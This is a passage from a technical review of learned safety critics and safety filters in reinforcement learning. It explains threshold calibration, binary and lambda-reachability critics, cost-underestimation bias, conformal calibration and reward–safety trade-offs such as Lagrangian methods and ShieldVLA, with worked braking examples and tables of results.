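Comparing the values with real outcomes avoids this problem. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai did this for a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road (*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, 2025). They trained five critics that differed only in their random starting weights. They ran each critic's safety policy from 10,000 sampled states and recorded how far the predicted value exceeded the value the policy achieved. They then raised each filter's threshold enough to cover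 about 94% of these errors.

| Critic | Correction to the threshold | Runs with a collision or road departure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| No filter | – | 46% |

The margin in this task is ten times the distance, so the corrections correspond to about 0.09 to 0.24 units on a road 2 units wide. Although the critics were trained the same way, the right threshold for one was almost three times as high as for another.

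The critics with the largest corrections also had the most failures, so a higher threshold did not make up for a worse critic. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a very cautious threshold can do harm because the safety policy takes over far from any danger, in situations it rarely encountered in training and may handle badly. A simpler explanation is that critic 2 and its policy were poor to begin with, which is why the correction was large. With 50 runs per critic, the experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the differences among the four better critics could be due to chance.

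A threshold also changes the states the system visits, which can make its calibration out of date. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about safety margins in a related filter. Engineers should check a margin on the states the final controller visits, but those states depend on the margin. The paper's solution is to test the complete controller with its policy and margin fixed, and the result no longer applies if either changes.

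### Binary safety critics

If a filter needs only the sign, a critic could learn the sign directly. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, train one that labels each action as safe (1) or unsafe (0). With this labelling, which reverses theirs, the equation is

b(s,a) = 0 if s is a failure; otherwise b(s,a) = max over a′ of b(s′,a′)

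An action is safe if the system has not yet failed and some safe action will be available in the next state. The equation for this condition has no discount, so it avoids the false-safe bias that discounting causes. It also has more than one solution.

One solution calls everything unsafe. For systems without randomness and with a finite number of actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a set of states in which the system can remain safe forever, and which it cannot enter from outside. An exact solution can therefore be too cautious, but it never labels an unsafe state as safe.

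It can be very cautious, though. The car in the running example cannot reverse, so it can never regain margin it has used up. Labelling a state as safe only if V is at least 12 m therefore satisfies the equation, as does any other cut-off above zero. A filter with the 12 m cut-off would forbid coasting from 22 m.

The training algorithm starts from examples that the designer knows to be safe. For a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, Castellano and colleagues used states close to upright. The algorithm trains the network on these examples, collects new experience and uses the equation to label further actions as unsafe. It then retrains the network until its predictions agree with the equation on all the data. The researchers found that the known-safe examples help prevent the network from labelling everything unsafe. In the car example, knowing that it is safe to be stopped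 1 m from the wall would rule out every cut-off above 1 m.

On the pendulum, the binary critic caused fewer failures during training than the margin critic of Fisac and colleagues. Its threshold stayed at ½, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The margin critic was completely safe only with its more cautious thresholds, which allowed fewer actions. This supports learning the sign directly, but the pendulum has only two state variables and five actions. The theorem also requires the equation to hold in every state, while the algorithm checks only the states in its data.

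A binary critic, like a critic that estimates expected crash cost, does not rank safe actions. An engineer also cannot add a buffer by moving the threshold, and would instead have to count every position within 1.5 m of the wall as a failure and train again.

Nearly binary values have a similar weakness. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares two margins for a simulated car, one from a failure classifier and one that changes smoothly. All the sampled actions received similarly high safety values with the classifier, whereas about half scored as less safe with the smooth margin. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) prefers an unbounded signed function to a classifier because the function's gradients reflect the shape of the nearby boundary and do not vanish.

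### A Q-learning filter with a derived threshold

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, keep a graded value but design the rewards so that zero separates safe states from doomed ones. The critic learns an ordinary discounted sum, so standard algorithms such as SAC need little change. Each step outside the failure set earns a reward between 0 and 1, equal to the distance from failure divided by the largest possible distance. Entering the failure set at step t costs

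1/(γᵗ(1 − γ))

The penalty grows with time to cancel the discount, so its discounted value at the start of the run is exactly 10 no matter when the failure happens. With γ = 0.9, the positive rewards add up to at most 10. The total is therefore negative if failure is unavoidable and positive if the system can stay safe.

A constant penalty would not achieve this. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for each safe step and a fixed penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. If failure follows seven safe steps, the discounted rewards sum to 5.2 and the discounted penalty is 4.8, so the state has a positive value even though failure is unavoidable. This works for the paper, which reads the value as a lower bound on the expected time to failure, but it would not work for a filter that tests the value's sign.

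With γ = 0.99, the growing penalty is about 270 for a failure at step 100 and about 2.3 million for one at step 1,000. Sue and colleagues therefore limit the length of each training run, and they include the time in the state because the penalty depends on it.

When a critic sums safety margins along a path, its values no longer measure the closest approach to failure. A path that passes 1 m from an obstacle and then stays 20 m away can easily have a higher sum than one that stays 5 m away throughout. Both values are positive, so an exact filter would allow either path, but a safety actor trained on this critic would then learn to take the riskier one. A threshold above zero makes the filter more cautious but doesn't guarantee any particular distance.

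The derived threshold holds only for exact values. Sue and colleagues say that zero may not be the right boundary for a learned critic, in which case the filter loses its guarantee. On a double integrator, however, the learned safe set at a threshold of zero lay entirely inside the exact one. For a simulated car driving around an obstacle, they searched for a good threshold and chose 67.38. With this threshold, every test run was safe and the average return was 7.1, compared with 2.8 for an equally safe Lagrange-multiplier method. Without a filter, the return was 46.4, but fewer than 2% of the runs were safe.

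They also tested the filter on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30° of vertical. Their training simulator had a typical error of about 15°, half the permitted range. The filter needed a threshold of 90 to work on the real limb. It kept the limb inside the boundary but was, in their words, "very conservative".

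## Why learned safety values are wrong, and how they are made more accurate

A single threshold cannot correct errors that differ from state to state, so the critic itself has to become more accurate. Its errors have three main sources: each update passes information about a failure back only one step, training the actor favours actions whose safety the critic overestimates, and the training data contain few failures.

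### Where the errors come from

Suppose a humanoid robot stumbles and falls 100 time steps later, which is two seconds at 50 steps a second. With one-step targets, the fall at first lowers only the value of the state just before it, and the lower value takes at least 100 updates to reach the stumble. In practice it takes many more, because training draws transitions in random order and computes targets from slowly updated copies of the critic. Each step back also adds a small fitting error.

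The actor tends to choose actions that the critic overrates, which can make an unsafe state look safe even when the critic is right on average. Twin critics reduce this tendency but do not remove it. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of −1 m and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about +0.5 m, so the state looks safe although every action leads to failure. The minimum in the safety target limits this effect, because no target can exceed the present margin. The limit doesn't help when a car is 11 m from the wall and going too fast to stop, because its present margin is still positive.

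Failures are rare in the data because a competent policy seldom fails. Where examples are missing, the critic's predictions depend on its initial values. Chen and colleagues set these above any margin the robot can reach, because the minimum in the critic's update can spread a value that is wrongly low but cannot raise it. The critic can then predict danger only after training on examples of it, so they disturb the robot at the start of every run.

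In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) tested robots in simulated navigation tasks. Because failures were rare, their critics underestimated expected cost early in training, and the robots exceeded the cost limit. They concluded that this underestimation was a bigger obstacle than the way the robots explored.

### Targets that look many steps ahead

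λ-Reachability, the method of Chen and colleagues, addresses the slow travel of danger signals. It builds each training target in four steps:

1. Pick a recorded state s_t and draw a random number of steps n, where the probability of n = k is (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. The average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99. (This λ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier.)
2. Find the worst recorded margin over the n states from s_t to s_{t+n−1}.
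3. With probability δⁿ, where δ is a constant below 1, also take the critic's estimate V(s_{t+n}). Otherwise replace it with a number larger than any margin, which the minimum ignores.
4. Train the critic towards the smallest of these numbers.

The doomed car from earlier has margins of 11, 1.5, −3 and −3.4 m under full braking. If an untrained critic rates every state at 10 m, the undiscounted one-step target for the first state is min{11, 10} = 10 m. With n = 3, the new target is −3 m or lower, whatever the critic predicts, so information about the crash reaches the first state in a single update.

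The random use of V(s_{t+n}) makes the update a contraction. If two estimates differ by at most D, their targets differ only when the estimate is used, so the average gap is at most D times the average of δⁿ. For the distribution above, this factor equals

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ)

When λ and δ are both 0.99, the factor is 0.497, so each full update roughly halves the bound on the error. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 updates.

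When λ = 0, n is always 1, so the target is min{g(s), V(s′)} with probability δ and g(s) otherwise. Its average equals the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues with γ = δ. So δ is still a kind of discount, but a larger λ makes it matter less. At δ = 0.8, the target gives the doomed car an exact value of +0.32 m with λ = 0 and −2.93 m with λ = 0.9, compared with a true value of −3.4 m.

Chen and colleagues prove that the solution approaches the policy's true worst margin as λ tends to 1. Their lower bound is the true value itself, because skipping the estimate ignores everything after step n, which can only raise the worst margin. Their upper bound is the average worst margin over n steps, which falls to the true value as n grows large enough to include the worst moment.

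For any λ below 1, the remaining error therefore makes states look safer than they are. Suppose the margin stays at 1 and then drops permanently to −1. With λ and δ at 0.99, the exact solution rates the state as safe if the drop is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 steps under ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99. Real recordings also end, so n cannot exceed the number of steps left in the run. Chen and colleagues leave open how large the resulting bias is.

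They add to the optimism by training on the smaller of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does. Larger values mean more danger in their paper, so this rule selects the more optimistic critic. They chose it to stop false alarms from spreading through the targets.

### The humanoid tests

Chen and colleagues first trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 joints to walk at a commanded speed. They then kept this policy fixed and trained critics to predict its worst future margin on flat ground, on rough ground, and on flat ground with balls flying at the robot at 3 to 6 m/s. The one-step baseline used ordinary discounting, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. Another critic learned directly from the worst margin in each complete run, which requires recordings that include the outcome.

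The percentages in the table are false-safe rates, which measure how often the critic rated a state as safe when the robot went on to fail from it.

| Critic | Flat ground | Rough ground | Thrown ball | Squared error, thrown ball | Thrown ball, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 0.21% | 6.49% | 6.12% | 0.13 | 30.54% |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.38% | 9.23% | 9.15% | 0.12 | 31.83% |
| λ = 0.5 | 31.91% | 45.45% | 48.02% | 0.16 | 48.35% |
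| λ = 0 | 47.42% | 60.17% | 59.63% | 0.18 | 53.99% |
| One-step baseline | 49.31% | 59.68% | 60.47% | 0.18 | 72.20% |
| Complete runs | 0.09% | 2.71% | 2.05% | 0.14 | 23.21% |

In simulation, the λ = 0.99 critic also gave at least 97.9% of the longest possible warning time on average, compared with about 22% for the baseline. The results at λ = 0 nearly matched the baseline's, as they should if the two updates are the same.

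In the ball task, the first critic and the baseline differ tenfold in false-safe rate but much less in average squared error (0.13 versus 0.18). Lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduced the squared error from 0.13 to 0.11 but raised the false-safe rate from about 6% to 18%. An error of 0.3 adds the same amount to the average wherever it occurs, but it changes the sign of the safety value only when the true value is within 0.3 of zero. Measuring errors at the boundary is therefore a better test of a critic that will be used as a filter.

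The baseline may be weaker than necessary. Every critic in simulation was trained for only 2,000 steps, which favours a method that spreads information quickly, and a final γ of 0.99 introduces some false-safe bias. All the critics also used the same random seed.

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained critics in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real G1 that people pushed or threw balls at. Longer horizons explain only part of the improvement in these tests, because the λ-Reachability critics also had extra training terms that the baseline lacked, including one that penalises wrong signs. The λ = 0 critic had these terms but a horizon of only one step, and its false-safe rate in the ball task was 54%, against 72% for the baseline. The extra terms therefore account for 18 of the 42 percentage points between the baseline and λ = 0.99, and the longer horizon accounts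 for the other 23 or so.

On real flat ground, λ = 0.5 gave the earliest warnings and the lowest false-safe rate, though its 18.8% was only slightly below the 20.3% for λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors make the distant future harder to predict, so critics with a shorter horizon cope better with the change from simulation to reality. Long horizons still helped with the ball, possibly because its path was smooth and a motion-capture system tracked it.

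The benefit that Chen and colleagues predict for TD3 and SAC is untested, and old data may prevent it. A 100-step target uses the safety margins that resulted from an older actor's actions, whereas a one-step target lets the current actor choose the next action. If the replay buffer contains a car coasting into a wall, the 100-step target treats the crash as unavoidable from the first state, even though the current actor would have braked. PPO and TRPO avoid this problem because they discard old data.

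### Critics that underestimate cost

Most work on this kind of bias concerns critics that estimate expected cost, where a large value means danger. The selection effect is then reversed, since selecting actions for low cost favours those whose cost the critic underestimates, which again produces false-safe errors.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critics' cost estimates in two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrange-multiplier method, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training. Taking the larger of two cost critics' estimates, the counterpart of TD3's rule, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

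Their own method, MICE, keeps a memory of recent states that incurred a cost. It adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them:

extra cost = √(sum over the 10 nearest stored states of ξ/(distance² + ξ))

With ξ = 0.001, a stored state at distance zero contributes 1 to the sum, and one at distance 0.1 contributes only 0.09. The critic's target becomes

y = cost + β × extra cost + γQ(s′,a′)

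The weight β rises when the critic's estimates have been below the costs observed in recent runs and falls when they have been above them. It also includes a factor γⁿ, where n here is the number of updates, so the extra cost fades. Gao and colleagues need this fading to prove that the critic converges to the true cost when the number of states is finite. At γ = 0.99, the factor drops below 0.01 after about 460 updates, so the protection is strongest early on.

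Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and six random seeds. MICE exceeded the limit less than the other methods while earning similar or higher rewards. In the four tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

In another test, a constant replaced the extra cost. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so greater pessimism did not reliably make the policy safer. Adding the same cost to every state gives the policy no reason to avoid one state rather than another. The memory does give it a reason, but only for hazards that the robot has already run into.

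The direction of the bias is harder to predict when the actor also pursues reward. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, fixed the Lagrange multiplier at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in a hopping-robot task. The same kind of critic overestimated the cost at some of these values and underestimated it at others. When the multiplier is zero, the actor ignores cost, so it doesn't favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. It starts to favour them as the multiplier grows.

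Because the multiplier changes throughout training, a fixed correction such as taking the larger estimate will sometimes be wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead train 10 to 20 critics, drop some of the lowest or highest estimates, and average the rest. The algorithm uses test runs of the current policy to check whether the average is too high or too low, then adjusts how many estimates to drop. An actor that maximises only the safety margin is simpler to correct for, because it always favours actions whose safety is overestimated.

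### Learning the spread of possible costs

Some critics learn the whole distribution of future costs, because an average can hide rare disasters. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) trains a critic to predict the mean and variance of the cost. It then limits the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost over a chosen fraction of runs with the highest costs. If costs follow a bell-shaped distribution, the average over the worst tenth of runs is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

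In a simulated navigation task, ordinary SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 14.3, just under the limit of 15. The worst tenth of runs averaged 141.8, so they accounted for nearly all of the cost. When Yang and colleagues limited the average cost of the worst tenth instead, it fell to 14.3 and the overall average fell to 1.4. The average return also fell, from 0.27 to −0.43.

The spread that this critic learns reflects randomness in the environment and the policy. It doesn't measure the critic's own error, and a critic trained on data with no hazards can predict a low cost with a narrow spread.

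Li and colleagues also use a distribution to correct the bias. In their method, COX-Q, each of several critics predicts a set of *quantiles*, the levels that the future cost stays below with given probabilities. The algorithm pools and sorts the quantiles from all the critics, then drops the lowest ones. If the pool is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 10, the mean is 3, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 4. Choosing how many quantiles to drop gives finer control than choosing between two critics.

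On robots with a speed limit, COX-Q reached high rewards with almost no cost in testing. On navigation tasks with rare costs, Li and colleagues turned off the dropping because it could slow learning too much, and instead limited an estimate of the worst costs. The quantile critics still had an advantage there, but only later in training. After an early period of underestimation, their bias settled near zero, while the other methods were too cautious or unstable.

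They also trained driving policies in a simulator and ran each one 2,000 times per scenario. Compared with SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, COX-Q reduced collisions from 194 to 99 when overtaking, from 33 to 12 at an intersection and from 55 to 21 at a T-junction. A variant with quantile critics but a different way of exploring had 97, 18 and 28 collisions, which suggests that much of the gain came from the critics. However, this variant ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking runs, while COX-Q never did. Each policy comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

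### Pessimism where the critic is unsure

A more direct way to avoid false-safe errors is to train the critic to overestimate danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) does this with a critic that estimates the probability of failure. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data, so actions that the data don't cover look risky.

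*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this pessimism often flattens the critic's estimates. If every unfamiliar action has an estimated failure probability close to 1, the slope between them is almost zero and gives the actor little guidance towards safer actions. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic is more pessimistic where it is uncertain, and doubles that pessimism where the predicted cost is above average. It measures uncertainty by how much a given example would change the critic's weights, which is typically more when there are few similar examples. After each update, it moves its most uncertain estimates towards its estimates for similar examples that it is confident about.

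They compared three critics with the true costs in a task where a car drives to a goal among hazards. Lower numbers are better.

| Critic | Error in the slope | Error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Conservative | 1.95 | 0.04 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The conservative critic had the worst slopes but the best contrast, so it may be poor for training an actor and still be a good basis for a filter. Bethell and colleagues did not test that use.

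The effect on behaviour was less clear than the effect on slopes. Across six tasks, the Uncertain Safety Critic had the lowest cost on three and the highest or joint highest reward on four. On the two button-pressing tasks, it reduced cost by almost 40% compared with an agent that had no safety critic. But compared with the conservative critic, its cost was 3% lower on one of these tasks and 8% higher on the other.

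### Calibration on held-out rollouts

Better training reduces errors but gives no bound on those that remain. Engineers can get a bound by testing the finished critic on runs it was not trained on, then using a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to turn the results into a threshold. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes the version for safety filters.

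Suppose an engineer has 99 held-out actions that led to failure and wants the filter to accept at most 5% of such actions. The engineer sorts them by the critic's Q-value and sets the threshold at the fifth highest. If that value is 0.6 m, the filter accepts only actions rated above 0.6 m. A new unsafe action is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the list, and the filter accepts it only if it ranks in the top five.

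This works for any critic, however bad. On the related problem of selecting safe data for offline training, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports no false certifications even with up to 30% of the labels used to train the score flipped, because the calibration labels were still correct. When preference data replaced the labelled calibration sample, only four of 15 tasks were safe. However, a bad critic gives unsafe actions high values, which raises the threshold and makes the filter reject more safe actions.

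The guarantee holds only if the new action comes from the same distribution as the calibration actions and the critic was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration data. Pushing the robot harder than during calibration, or retraining the critic on the calibration data, breaks the guarantee.

Even when both conditions hold, the 5% is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 99 actions per set, about one set in 20 gives a threshold that lets through more than 9% of unsafe actions. The 5% also applies to a single unsafe action, not to a whole run. If a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions in a run and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

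Stricter limits require more held-out unsafe actions, at least 99 for a limit of 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%. Simulators can supply them, but on a real robot the shortage of failures that made the critic inaccurate also makes the critic hard to calibrate.

Another version gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen confidence, rather than on average over calibration sets. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes an error allowance e such that, with that confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states rated above e are unsafe. That fraction depends on how the engineer samples the states. If most samples lie far from any obstacle, a small fraction can still include many of the states near the boundary.

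*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts such an allowance from every value. This moves the boundary of the safe set but does not change the slopes. Calibration can therefore make a filter more cautious, but it cannot correct errors in the slopes used to train an actor.

Sampling near the boundary uses test runs more efficiently. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which decides whether to approve whole policies for use, wrongly approved 4.4% after 152 runs close to the estimated boundary, compared with 8.6% after 400 runs spread over a grid or chosen at random. Runs chosen near the boundary don't follow the distribution that the robot will meet, so the method keeps a separate set for calibration.

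Adaptive methods such as ACoFi, the filter that adjusts its threshold as it runs, do not need the distribution to stay the same, but they bound only the long-run average error rate. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) compares this guarantee to a regret bound, which limits the total of past mistakes without guaranteeing that the next decision is right. For ACoFi, an error is an action that is unsafe according to the learned value, and Huriot and colleagues do not assume that the backup policy is safe. A filter with a 1% limit could make 36 such errors in a row and still be within the limit over 3,600 decisions.

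## Combining reward with safety in one policy

An actor trained only for safety will stop the car and keep it stopped, and a safety filter needs a separate controller to drive. A single policy can instead learn both to earn reward and to stay safe. The scale of the safety values then also determines how much reward the policy will give up for each metre of margin.

### Adding the safety value to the reward

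Lagrangian SAC trains one critic for the return, Q_r, and another for safety, Q. The actor maximises the average of

Q_r(s,a) + λQ(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

After each batch, the multiplier λ changes according to

λ ← max{0, λ − ηQ(s,a)}

The multiplier λ rises while the actor's choices have negative safety values and falls when they have positive ones. Lagrangian PPO does the same with advantages, replacing the usual advantage with A_r + λA, where A_r is the reward advantage and A is the safety advantage. Most published versions use a critic to estimate expected cost and compare that estimate with a budget, but the mechanism is the same.

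Suppose the car 22 m from the wall earns one point for each metre it covers in the next second. Q_r is then 7.5 for braking, 10 for coasting and 11 for accelerating, while the safety values are still 12, 2 and −3.4 m. Without the entropy bonus, the actor accelerates if λ is below 0.185, coasts if λ is between 0.185 and 0.25, and brakes if λ is above 0.25. Coasting is the best choice because it is the faster of the two safe actions, but the actor chooses it only in the narrow middle range of λ.

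If the safety critic halves every value, both limits double. At λ = 0.22 the car should coast, but with the halved values it accelerates, because the safety term is half as large as it should be. The multiplier can compensate by rising twice as high, but halving the values also halves each increase. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the car stops accelerating after 6 updates with the correct values and after 22 with the halved ones. In PPO, an engineer could cancel the halving by normalising the two advantages separately before adding them.

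An offset causes a different problem. Adding 4 m to every safety value doesn't change the actor's choice at a given λ, because every action gains the same amount. But acceleration now has a safety value of 0.6 m, so λ falls to zero and the car drives into the wall. Subtracting 4 m instead gives coasting a value of −2 m, so λ keeps rising until the car brakes. Many PPO versions avoid this problem by updating λ from the costs measured in actual runs.

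Even with exact values, λ keeps oscillating around 0.185 in this example. It rises by 0.034 whenever the car accelerates and falls by 0.02 whenever the car coasts, so the car accelerates about 37% of the time. The average safety value is then zero. This meets the constraint only because the 2 m left over after coasting offsets the 3.4 m overshoot after accelerating, which could not happen with a cost that is never negative.

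*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general reason for such oscillations. The theory behind multipliers guarantees a good policy at the end of training, but not good intermediate policies. Training is also slow, because in principle each new λ requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem.

### A multiplier for each state

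A single multiplier also applies the same trade-off everywhere. If the car is 200 m from the wall at 10 m/s, its safety values are 190, 180 and 174.6 m. The gaps between them are the same as at 22 m, so a multiplier λ high enough to stop the car accelerating near the wall also stops it accelerating 200 m away, where there is no danger.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, used one multiplier to train a policy on a nearly identical braking task, with the same maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². They ran the policy from a grid of 10,000 starting states, and the states from which it stopped in time matched the exact safe set poorly.

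Their own algorithm, FAC, replaces λ with a neural network λ(s) that outputs a multiplier for each state. It builds on SAC and requires the expected discounted cost from every feasible starting state to stay within a budget. In theory, the multiplier behaves in one of three ways:

- Where the policy is comfortably within the budget, λ(s) falls to zero and only reward matters.
- Where the budget restricts the policy, λ(s) settles at a positive value.
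- Where no policy can meet the budget, λ(s) grows without limit and the actor concentrates on reducing cost.

The multiplier therefore also indicates which states are infeasible, but in practice someone has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as infinite. Ma and colleagues used the ratio of the average gradient of the return to that of the cost, which gave a cut-off of 2 in their navigation tasks. Halving the cost critic's values would double this ratio, so the cut-off depends on the units of both reward and cost.

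The FAC experiments used two simulated robots that had to collect bonuses while avoiding obstacles. The robots were allowed to take dangerous actions on up to 10% of steps, and a run counted as dangerous if it exceeded that limit.

| Method | Return, button task | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Return, driving task | Dangerous runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 17.1 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |
| CPO | 25.7 | 73 | 18.6 | 77 |
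| TRPO with one multiplier | 18.8 | 52 | 12.5 | 69 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 20.5 | 66 | 11.0 | 47 |

In the button task, the states visited by TRPO had estimated costs spread almost evenly around the limit. The average was acceptable, but about half the states exceeded the limit. FAC moved most of the distribution below the limit.

Some of the improvement may come from greater caution overall, since FAC's average rate of dangerous actions was about 6%, well below the limit. Giving the other methods a 6% limit would have shown how much the separate multipliers contributed. FAC also constrains expected cost, so a state can count as feasible even if some danger lies ahead.

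Ma and colleagues prove, under strong convexity assumptions, that the best return with per-state limits is at least as high as with a limit on the average. If every starting state is feasible, it cannot be higher, because any policy that meets the limit in each state also meets it on average. In that case, the theorem can establish at most that the two returns are equal.

### Reward inside the safe set, safety outside it

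In 2022, Dongjie Yu and colleagues introduced reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which uses a critic to estimate the worst future safety margin. In the feasible region, where safety is still possible, the policy maximises return while keeping its safety value non-negative. Outside it, the policy maximises only the safety value. The method still enforces the constraint with a multiplier for each state.

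RESPO, which Milan Ganai and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to systems with randomness. It learns how likely the current policy is to reach a failure and uses this probability to weight return against cost. In infeasible states, the policy minimises total future cost instead of maximising the worst margin. If a robot is already 3 m inside a forbidden zone, leaving sooner lowers its total cost but cannot raise its worst margin from now on above −3 m.

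Feasible Policy Iteration (FPI), the method of Yang and colleagues, repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the return of the current policy.
2. Find the states from which this policy stays safe indefinitely.
3. Improve the policy, maximising return inside that region without leaving it, and reducing danger outside it.

The timid driver from the earlier example can stop from 22 m but not from 15 m, so FPI would train that policy for speed at 22 m and for harder braking at 15 m. Once the policy can stop from 15 m, that state becomes part of the safe region and FPI trains for speed there too.

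Yang and colleagues prove that the region never shrinks and converges to the full safe set, and that the return inside it never falls. The proof assumes exact values and a system with finitely many states and no randomness. It allows any measure of danger that identifies the region correctly, because "we only care about where the feasible states are located".

The size of the values matters again once a neural network estimates them. The practical version learns a danger score, γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until failure. The score is close to 1 just before a failure and exactly 0 if the policy never fails. A network rarely outputs exactly zero, so Yang and colleagues treat scores below 0.1 as safe. If γ is 0.99, an action counts as safe even if it leads to failure, as long as the failure is more than 229 steps away. An unsafe action with a true score of 0.15 would also pass if the network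 estimated half that value. Inside the region treated as safe, the actor's objective includes a term that falls steeply as the score approaches 0.1, so errors in the score change the actor's behaviour even when they don't move the score across that limit.

Yang and colleagues compared FPI with other methods on 12 simulated tasks. On the four grid worlds, FPI excluded an action as soon as its danger score marked it as unsafe. The Lagrangian version avoided unsafe actions only after its multiplier had grown enough for the penalty to outweigh the reward, and it learned more slowly and with large oscillations. On four control tasks, which included following another car and flying a quadrotor, FPI had no violations from any tested starting state, while every other learning method had some on at least one task. On four robot-navigation tasks, FPI still had some violations, though close to zero.

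### ShieldVLA: a gate on the policy update

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) apply the switching idea when fine-tuning vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They train the policy with PPO and train a safety critic with the discounted worst-margin update of Fisac and colleagues. The critic learns from a replay buffer, so rare failures remain available for training.

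For each recorded image, the algorithm takes the policy's average action ā and checks whether Q(s,ā) exceeds a threshold δ. If it does, the algorithm applies the ordinary PPO update for reward. Otherwise, it leaves reward out of the update and changes the policy to raise Q(s,ā). A coefficient β sets the strength of this safety update and rises while the measured cost per run exceeds a budget. After training, the policy runs without a filter.

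Suppose the car 22 m from the wall can choose any acceleration up to 2 m/s². With exact values and δ = 0, reward raises the acceleration to about 0.78 m/s², where Q is zero, and the safety update lowers it again if it goes higher, so the policy learns to drive at the edge of the safe set. Setting δ to 1.5 m lowers the acceleration to 0.2 m/s² and leaves room for error. Adding 4 m to every value makes even full acceleration count as safe, as it does with a filter that tests against zero, so the safety update never applies. Halving the values only weakens the safety update, which β can correct.

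Camera images don't include a measured margin, so Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model score each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. They added up the scores with fixed weights and converted the sum to a margin, using labels that recorded only whether anything unsafe happened during the run. A margin of zero means that the odds of danger are even and doesn't correspond to a physical distance, so δ has no natural unit either.

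These margins are noisy. In a test on 160 robot positions that focused on the moments before contact, the best scoring system ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The critic may also have the same end-of-run error as unmodified TD3, because the paper gives its target for the last action as only (1 − γ)g(s). Contact ends the run in the robot-arm task, so if the code follows this formula, the gate relies on δ to reject actions that end in a collision.

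The main comparison was with SafeVLA, which uses PPO with one multiplier. A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task without any violation. Cost is the total cost of each run, averaged over runs.

| Task | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
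| Household robot, navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

The average reduction in cost is 47%. Tayal and Nambi report 57%, which would be right if the cost on the first task were zero. They state that it is zero in the text but give 1.3 in their table. On every task, at least 32% of runs failed or involved a violation, so these policies are far from ready to run without supervision.

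Another policy for the wheeled robot used the same critic but replaced the gate with the penalty λ max{0, −Q(s,ā)}, to separate the effect of the gate from that of the critic. This penalty is zero in safe states, but one λ has to work in all the others. In the car example, λ = 0.3 is enough to stop the car accelerating from 22 m. From 25.3 m, where accelerating would overshoot by only 0.1 m, λ has to exceed 10. The penalty version succeeded in 33% of runs, against 54% with the gate, and its cost was 7.8 against 6.9. The gate clearly improved success, but the difference in cost is only about twice the variation between ShieldVLA's training runs.

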